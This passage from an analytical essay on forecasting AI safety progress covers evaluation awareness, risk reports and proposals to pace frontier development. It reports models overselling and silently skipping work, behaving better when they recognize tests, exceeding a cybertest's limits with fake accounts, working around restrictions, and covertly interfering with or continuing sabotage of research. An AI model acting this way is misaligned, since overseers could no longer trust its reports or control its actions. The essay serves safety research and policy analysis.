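Hubinger gave a lower figure only for the first danger. Good behaviour from models that have had little training on long real-world tasks is weak evidence about what that training will do. He also thinks the misaligned characters seen so far were easy to catch because they wrote down their bad reasoning, and that more capable models will be better at hiding it.

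Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety research group Redwood Research, disagrees even about current models. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, he reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often oversold their work and left parts of it undone without saying so. When he gave Opus 4.5 a small research project that involved reproducing a published result, it often skipped substantial parts. If he then asked whether it had followed all the instructions, it immediately said it hadn't. AI reviewers missed many of these problems, sometimes even after he told them which kind of cheating to look for.

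Leike's audits and Greenblatt's experience can both be accurate because they concern different behaviour. Audits test whether a model can be provoked into doing something plainly wrong. Greenblatt gives models long, difficult tasks whose results are hard to check, to see whether they work honestly. He thinks Anthropic has partly overfitted to its own measures, meaning its models improved more on those measures than in general. His evidence is mostly one person's experience with unusual tasks, without measured rates, so it shows that a problem exists better than it shows how common it is.

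Greenblatt also gives a 70% chance that, by default, the problem will be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like his, and a 45% chance that it will be almost gone. Overselling makes models less useful, so companies have a commercial reason to fix the versions they can detect. Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it had finished a task fits this prediction. But he thinks similar behaviour is very likely to persist on tasks where experts often disagree and nobody can check the answer quickly. Much of the safety research that companies hope to automate involves such tasks.

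Greenblatt and Garriga-Alonso differ most over how much effort matters. Transformer quotes Greenblatt's view that risk is "very elastic to how much people try". He has written that political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety could bring the existential risk from misalignment down to 7%. If he is right, a single trend line is a poor basis for a forecast, because the rate of progress depends on how much effort people choose to make.

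### When a model recognizes the test

Evaluation awareness could make part of the trend an illusion. Let *w* be the share of tests that a model recognizes, *a* its rate of misbehaviour in those, and *u* its rate in the rest:

measured rate = *w* × *a* + (1 − *w*) × *u*

Suppose a model misbehaves 2% of the time when it recognizes a test and 20% of the time when it doesn't. If it recognizes 10% of its tests, the measured rate is 18.2%. If its successor misbehaves at the same two rates but recognizes 60% of its tests, the measured rate falls to 9.2%. Misbehaviour appears to have roughly halved, although the new model is no safer in real use.

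The timing makes this worth checking. Agentic misalignment dropped to almost nothing with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that this model was also far better than earlier ones at knowing when it was in a test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that in about 29% of transcripts from the main set, a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, privately considered that it might be in a test.

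If the model behaved perfectly in the 29% of transcripts where it recognized a test, but would otherwise have misbehaved as often as in the rest, its true rate of misbehaviour would be about 1.4 times the measured rate. That difference is much too small to explain a large improvement. However, awareness rose sharply in tests of shutdown resistance and highly autonomous work, where misbehaviour matters most. If the model recognized 90% of the tests in one of those categories, the true rate there could be ten times the measured rate. The 29% also excludes any recognition that Anthropic's methods failed to detect.

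Anthropic has tried to measure the effect by looking at models' internal activity. For Opus 4.5, Leike writes, the team found and removed a set of training data that was causing much of the awareness. The finished model was much less aware and also much less misaligned. If awareness had been hiding a lot of misbehaviour, reducing awareness should have revealed more of it. Leike's best guess is that awareness had a minor effect compared with the real progress. This is the best evidence that the gains are mostly genuine, though other training may have changed at the same time, and Leike says he can't speak for other companies' models.

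METR (2026), an independent organization that evaluates AI risks, was less comfortable when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the danger of sabotage by Opus 4.6. It mainly disagreed with Anthropic about how sensitive the company's alignment tests were, since evaluation awareness might weaken them. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one of its limitations that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

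A more direct remedy is to build tests that models can't recognize. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a set-up whose transcripts none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real use. In later tests by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), no model began sabotaging research unprompted. When the institute tested whether models would continue a sabotage attempt already under way, Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time, Opus 4.6 did so 3% of the time, and Opus 4.7 never did. The institute warned that models' growing awareness of tests remains a problem.

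#### An unresolved case

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of a UK AISI cybersecurity test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. The company and the institute investigated separately, and both found much less of this behaviour in newer models. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they didn't agree on the reason. Anthropic suggested that better alignment training may have contributed, while the institute couldn't rule out that the newer models were being careful because they recognized the test. The two investigations couldn't fully separate better behaviour from better detection of tests.

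Awareness can also make a model behave worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of a simulation. It also frequently went ahead in situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. In July, the model was wrong to think that nothing was real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model holds this belief. So a forecaster can't correct for awareness just by assuming that models are worse than they look.

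### Failures that older tests missed

A model can improve on every existing test and still fail in a new way. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model trained to work on its own for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model did things that OpenAI's earlier tests had not caught. Previous models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. It could also take a series of steps that each looked acceptable but together led to something its users would not have approved.

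OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on what had gone wrong, trained the model further, and added a monitor that follows the whole task instead of single actions. It then restored limited access. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, and what they missed was minor. OpenAI reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since.

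Greater persistence made the model more useful but also created the problem, so in this case a gain in capability reduced safety. The repair was mostly deliberate, but one part is harder to classify. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and training them to remember better kept the model aligned for longer. A company would want that skill for commercial reasons anyway, so some of this gain would probably have come without a safety team.

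The episode is also relevant to Hubinger's third danger, because it involved a model trained for long tasks. But it only partly supports his worry, since OpenAI's examples show a model pursuing its users' goals too hard, with no sign that it was seeking power for itself.

### Low risk without safety progress

In its August risk report, Anthropic judged the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings to be low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on that report, points out that this is an increase from "very low" in the previous one. A low estimate of present risk can still look like evidence that alignment is going well.

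The company argues that its models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment would probably have shown up already, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the harm from any that had gone unnoticed. Each of these could lower the risk by itself, so a reader needs to know which one lowers it most.

METR reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They described their review as relatively lightweight. It relied only on Anthropic's internal version of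 the report, and Anthropic could veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions.

A simple product shows why the reason for a low figure matters. Suppose catastrophe requires a model that is able to cause one, that tries to, and that gets past the safeguards:

| | Able | Tries | Safeguards fail | Risk | Risk if "able" rises to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, doubtful alignment | 2% | 10% | 50% | 0.1% | 2.5% |
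| Strong model, good alignment | 50% | 0.4% | 50% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Both models start with the same low risk, but only the second model's risk is low because of alignment. The first is less capable, and it becomes 25 times as dangerous once it matches the second's capability, even if its alignment stays the same. Under the accounting rule, its low starting risk means that the required safety is still low, not that safety has improved. A forecaster who counted that low risk as progress would be relying on protection that disappears as models become more capable.

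Some of that protection may already be disappearing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on much greater access to company data, agreed in November that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low. It also found that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

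### Comparisons that would separate the causes

Researchers could fill in all four cells of a table like the one about jailbreaks by training a smaller and a larger model, each with and without a particular safety step. They would also need to check how often each version recognizes a test, in case the safety step taught the model to spot tests rather than behave better. Companies already have some of the models needed. The early and released versions of Opus 4 come close to such a comparison, as do the versions of Opus 4.5 from before and after Anthropic removed the data that caused evaluation awareness.

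This won't reveal much about dangers that haven't appeared yet. For those, Hubinger wants researchers to build "model organisms", models that they deliberately make misaligned so that they know what a good test should find. He thinks training on long tasks is now just about ready to be studied this way.

Another approach is to compare developers. Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's models all improved in late 2025, perhaps because they all became more capable, or because the three companies worked on the same well-known failures or copied one another's solutions. Following changes over time would be more informative. Suppose two companies' models become equally more capable, and one company keeps its safety spending steady while the other halves it. If misbehaviour falls from 20% to 10% at the first and from 20% to 16% at the second, the six-point difference is a rough estimate of what the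 extra spending achieved. It is rough because companies also differ in their data, products and customers. To make such comparisons possible, companies would have to publish how many people and how much computing power they devote to safety each year.

Tests written after a model has finished training show whether an improvement extends beyond the cases its developer worked on. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran such tests in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, after Anthropic had reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. They searched for new scenarios in which models from six developers would misbehave. In one, a model had to help with an experiment it objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 11 of 20 runs and Kimi K2.6 in one, while the ten other models never did so in 200 runs combined. Most of those ten blocked or changed the work without permission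 in at least a quarter of their runs, but told the team.

Secret interference was rare, which is encouraging because developers can't have trained their models on a scenario that didn't exist yet. But Lynch and colleagues were looking for failures, and they adjusted the scenario while trying it on particular models, especially Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They therefore warn against ranking models by these rates. The samples are also small. A model that never misbehaves in 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to about 16%.

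To measure progress with such a test, researchers would need to run it on older models too. If misbehaviour fell from 60% to zero on the old test, but only from 60% to 40% on a new one, about a third of the gain would have carried over to the new test. The oldest Claude model that Lynch and colleagues included was Opus 4.5, which came out after most of the improvement that Leike describes, so their results can't show how models behaved before it. Once researchers publish a new test, developers can train against it, so each later comparison needs another new test.

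## Recalculating how much deliberate work is needed

An analyst who has some idea of what made AI systems safer can work out how much improvement is still needed. The arithmetic is short, and most of the difficulty is in choosing what to count.

### Setting up the calculation

The analyst starts with a measurable safety property, such as the number of serious failures per task when AI agents work on their own. "Serious" needs a definition (deleting a customer's data, say, or working around a security control). That definition has to stay the same throughout, because the results of two tests for what sounds like the same property can move in opposite directions.

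The next step is to choose a risk limit. Allowing no more serious failures a year than now limits the total harm. A limit on failures per task is much weaker, because the total can still grow as fast as use does. People who say models are getting safer and people who say risk is rising may have different limits in mind.

The analyst then projects how much people will use AI agents and what the agents will be able to do. Together with the limit, these projections give the required safety, which here is a failure rate:

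required failure rate = failures allowed per year / projected tasks per year

The last step is to divide the failure rate expected in the baseline by the required rate. The result is the factor by which the rate still has to fall. This calculation is worth doing for three baselines: a frozen one, one with only by-product progress, and one in which the recent trend continues.

### A worked case

In this example with invented figures, AI agents carry out 1 million tasks this year and fail seriously in 100 of them. The number of tasks grows fivefold a year, failures per task halve every year, and the limit is 100 serious failures a year.

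Next year there will be 5 million tasks, so the failure rate has to fall fivefold to keep the total at 100 serious failures. The trend lowers it twofold, so a further 2.5-fold reduction is needed. The same shortfall recurs each year and compounds. By the third year, agents carry out 125 million tasks. The failure rate is an eighth of what it was at the start but still about 15.6 times too high, so there are about 1,560 serious failures instead of 100.

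To separate out by-product progress, the analyst needs to know how much of the halving came from work aimed at these failures. Suppose the old model fails 100 times per million tasks. The new model fails 71 times before targeted safety training and 50 times after it. Going from 100 to 71 and going from 71 to 50 are both falls by a factor of about 1.41, so half of the improvement came from targeted work. (Any extra benefit that safety training has on a more capable model counts as targeted work.)

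| Baseline | Assumed cause of improvement | Yearly fall in failure rate | Failures in year 3 | Further fall needed each year | Further fall needed by year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | None, since techniques stay as they are | None | 12,500 | 5-fold | 125-fold |
| By-product only | Greater capability | 1.41-fold | About 4,420 | 3.5-fold | 44-fold |
| Recent trend continued | Greater capability, plus targeted work at its present level | 2-fold | About 1,560 | 2.5-fold | 15.6-fold |

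The accounting rule adds baseline progress to remaining work, but these factors multiply. Taking logarithms allows them to be added, and the simplest way to do this is to count halvings. A fivefold fall is about 2.32 halvings. The recent trend contributes one halving each year, or 43% of what is needed. By-product progress contributes half a halving, or about 22%, so people have to produce the other 78% deliberately, and they are already producing part of it.

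The share of the work attributed to the trend depends on the scale. If the analyst counts failures instead of halvings, the trend removes about 10,940 of the 12,400 excess failures in the third year, or 88%. That figure is correct, but it makes the job sound nearly finished when the failure rate still has to fall 15.6-fold. Likewise, the 77% of emissions cuts built into the median "no policy" climate scenario becomes about 64% on a logarithmic scale.

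It makes sense to measure carbon dioxide in tonnes because each tonne adds roughly the same warming. Research is usually better measured in halvings, provided each halving takes about as much work as the last. If later halvings are harder, even the 43% figure makes the trend look better than it is.

### Where the climate comparison fails

AI safety has no common unit like a tonne of carbon. Deleting the wrong files and hiding sabotage are both serious failures for an agent, but it makes little sense to add them together. An analyst therefore has to repeat the calculation for each safety property, and can't use a surplus in one to offset a shortfall in another.

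The records are also short. Suppose the evidence for the halving is that testers saw 40 failures with the old model and 20 with the new one over the same number of tasks. With counts that small, the true improvement could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2-fold to 3.4-fold (a 95% interval). Extending those rates for three years gives a remaining gap of anywhere from 3-fold to 78-fold, so the 15.6-fold estimate is far less precise than it looks.

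Climate damage builds up from billions of tonnes of emissions, but a single AI failure could do most of the harm. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic failure is 1% this year, and the expected number of such failures grows 2.5-fold a year, like the serious failures in the example. The chance in the third year alone is about 15%, and there may well have been no earlier failure to warn anyone. Testing can't easily provide that warning. The required rate in the third year is one serious failure in 1.25 million tasks. To be 95% confident that a model meets it, testers would need to see about 3.75 million realistic tasks without a serious failure, and even that result would be doubtful if the model could recognize tests.

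Finally, the required level of safety rises with capability, because each failure of a more capable AI agent can do more damage. The climate target of about 500 parts per million, by contrast, didn't change when engineers built a better turbine. If the average harm per failure doubles every year in the worked case, keeping total harm constant takes a tenfold fall in the failure rate each year. The trend leaves a fivefold reduction each year to deliberate work, which compounds to 125-fold after three years. That equals the gap calculated with no safety progress and no increase in harm per failure.

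### Two ways to misuse the result

Suppose a company looks only at the trend, concludes that failures per task will keep halving, and moves the people responsible for half of that progress to capability work. If by-product progress continues alone, the third-year gap is 44-fold instead of 15.6-fold, and there are about 4,420 serious failures instead of 1,560. The company now has to find another one and a half halvings over three years. It may not notice this for some time, because it planned as if the trend were a property of the models and left out the people who produced half of it.

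The opposite mistake is to present the frozen baseline as a prediction. Suppose a campaigner warns of 12,500 serious failures in the third year, the government passes a law, and the actual number is 1,000. The campaigner credits the law with preventing 11,500 failures, but compared with the recent trend it prevented about 560, so the claim is about 20 times too large. Crediting climate policy with the whole gap between RCP8.5 and actual emissions is a similar mistake.

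The smaller figure may also be wrong. If companies would have dropped their targeted safety work without the law, the correct baseline is 4,420 failures, and the law prevented about 3,420. Measuring the models can't establish what the companies would have done.

### From the gap to a decision

The continued-trend baseline suits a foundation that wants to add to existing work, and the by-product baseline suits an executive considering cuts to a safety team. A legislator can use the frozen baseline to see how much of a reassuring forecast depends on progress that hasn't happened yet.

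People can also close the gap by reducing how fast safety needs to improve. If the number of tasks only doubled each year, the existing trend would hold failures at 100.

How much a slowdown helps depends on what drives the safety trend. Suppose the number of tasks takes two years to grow fivefold instead of one. If failures per task halve every year regardless of the slowdown, they fall fourfold in that time, and the gap left for deliberate work to close shrinks from 2.5-fold to 1.25-fold. But if failures per task halve only with each new generation of models, and generations also come half as often, the gap is still 2.5-fold and arrives a year later.

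### Making capability wait for safeguards

A rule can also remove the need to forecast safety. In the worked case, a regulator could let companies run only as many tasks as would keep serious failures at 100 a year, given the latest measured failure rate. In the third year, companies could run 8 million tasks if the rate had halved annually, or 2.8 million if only by-product progress had arrived. A company that had overestimated safety progress would lose sales instead of exposing the public to more failures.

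On 30 November 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both proposed something along these lines. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), a short commentary with the same title, quotes their two principles: the limits should evolve, and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Downes reads this as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh, but a threshold restrains a company only if someone else can tell when the safeguards are insufficient.

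*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier. The evaluators would be outsiders with roughly the access of employees. Under the speed limit, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build later ones. Amodei also wants governments to be able to block the training of a model, or its use inside the company, if the risk to the public is unacceptable.

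Anthropic has tried a version of this on itself. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei explaining that the company decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had, and delayed training its next model until January. For those six weeks at least, Anthropic held back capability for the sake of safety, much as it had promised in 2023 before it withdrew its broader commitment to pause.

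#### The forecast behind the slowdown

Amodei's wider argument still depends on safety progress. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) quotes his September view that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. That can be true only if researchers achieve a great deal in that time. In November he added that the right choices can make the risks "very small".

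Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, but agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligence with high confidence, even with AI helping with the research.

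Amodei and Lifland disagree about the rate of safety progress, though neither gives one. In the worked case, if use and capability stopped growing in the third year and failures kept halving annually, closing the 15.6-fold gap would take about four more years. If failures halved four times a year, it would take about one. These figures are invented, so they can't settle who is right, but they show that Amodei and Lifland would need to compare their estimates of how quickly failures halve.

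#### How much time the proposals buy

Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, which has estimated how long several measures would delay advanced AI.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay in training | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research, which Anthropic is trying | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for automation of nearly all white-collar work |
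| 60- to 90-day wait across the industry | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months for the same two milestones |
| 15% cap on the computing power that companies use for capability research | About a year for the "intelligence explosion", when AI research by AI speeds up sharply |

The first three rows are medians of wide distributions. The estimates for the waits assume that companies keep to them throughout the period of rapid progress. Gould and Bostock report that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their result is a useful check on the calculation but not independent evidence.

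The six-week delay has so little effect on this measure because Anthropic's other research continues while the training run is on hold. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The two views are compatible because Amodei is talking about the setback to Anthropic and Lifland about when dangerous capabilities arrive.

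If failures per task halve every year, two or three extra days lower them by about half a percent. But the estimate covers only the timing of capability. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from capability teams to projects focused on alignment and related work. That is deliberate progress, and it could easily matter more than the three days, depending on what those people produce.

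#### Objections to waiting for proof

A company that delays capability development until safety catches up has to measure safety progress instead of forecasting it, and the measurement it needs may not exist. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, separates three things developers need: safety progress, the ability to evaluate risk, and the ability to restrain capability. A company with this rule can get by with slow safety progress, but depends heavily on the other two.

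Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, also from the AI Futures Project, doubts that anyone can evaluate risk well enough. A safety case is a reasoned argument, with evidence, that a system won't cause harm or escape control. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing one for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgement while under great pressure to let development continue, and companies would proceed dangerously with the auditors' approval.

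Westover also thinks the brakes would come too late, as they would for a driver who waits until the edge of a cliff to find out how well they work. A company can also do harm before it releases anything, because someone may steal its methods and use them. This objection is stronger against rules that block only a model's release than against Amodei's proposal, which also covers training and internal use. Amodei's own delay was partly to improve security.

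Westover also objects, less prominently, that a strict rule might pause AI for too long, which would delay the benefits and could let an adversary build powerful AI first. A rule-maker who demands proof that no one can supply is in effect assuming that safety won't improve, much like a forecaster who treats a frozen baseline as a prediction.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's September essay, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Embedded evaluators and a government veto would partly address this objection, but a company's voluntary delay does not.

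#### Limits that need no safety test

Measuring capability is easier than measuring safety, but it has problems too. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes common limits that each laboratory would cross only after reaching a milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. OpenAI suggests basing these limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, objects that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which it doesn't measure.

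Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* finds that among models anyone can download, capability at a given perplexity rose about half as fast as capability at the frontier. If the same holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, capping perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress, and the required level of safety would keep rising.

In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests a fixed testing period that doesn't depend on a judgement about safety or a capability score. A company would file a digital fingerprint of each new version of a model with an auditor, then use that version only for safety testing until the period ends. The period might start at 10 days and rise towards 90, because more capable models may have problems that take longer to surface. Compliance is simple to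 check, but whoever sets the period still has to guess how long testers need.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes the 15% cap, enforced through audited reports of how companies use their computing power. In one illustration, a company cuts capability research from 64% of its computing power to 19% and raises other research, which includes safety, from 4% to 11%. That would slow the growth in required safety while nearly tripling the resources for meeting it. Larsen and Dean expect the year gained to be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to put a more durable policy in place.

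I think waiting for demonstrated safeguards makes most sense where testers can tell whether a safeguard works, as with filters against known kinds of misuse. For hidden misalignment, where nobody can yet say what evidence would be enough, a fixed limit on computing power is harder to argue away. But whoever sets the limit may slow AI by far too much or too little, and has to revise it as evidence on safety comes in.

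### A checklist for forecasts and plans

An author who expects AI to become safer can make the assumption easy to check:

- Name the safety property, the test that measures it and the risk limit.
- Project use, capability and the harm that one failure could do, and derive the required safety from them.
- Report the remaining gap under all three baselines, as ranges if the record is short.
- State what causes the improvement in each baseline, who does the work and who pays for it.
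- List the laws, pauses and research programmes that the forecast already counts on.
- Label the frozen baseline as a measure of the work required, and put a best guess beside it.
- Say which result, by which date, would show that safety is falling behind, and what will wait if it does.
- Publish the data that outsiders need. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers a starting point: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.
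- Keep the old baseline when updating it, and show how much of the progress since then took deliberate work.
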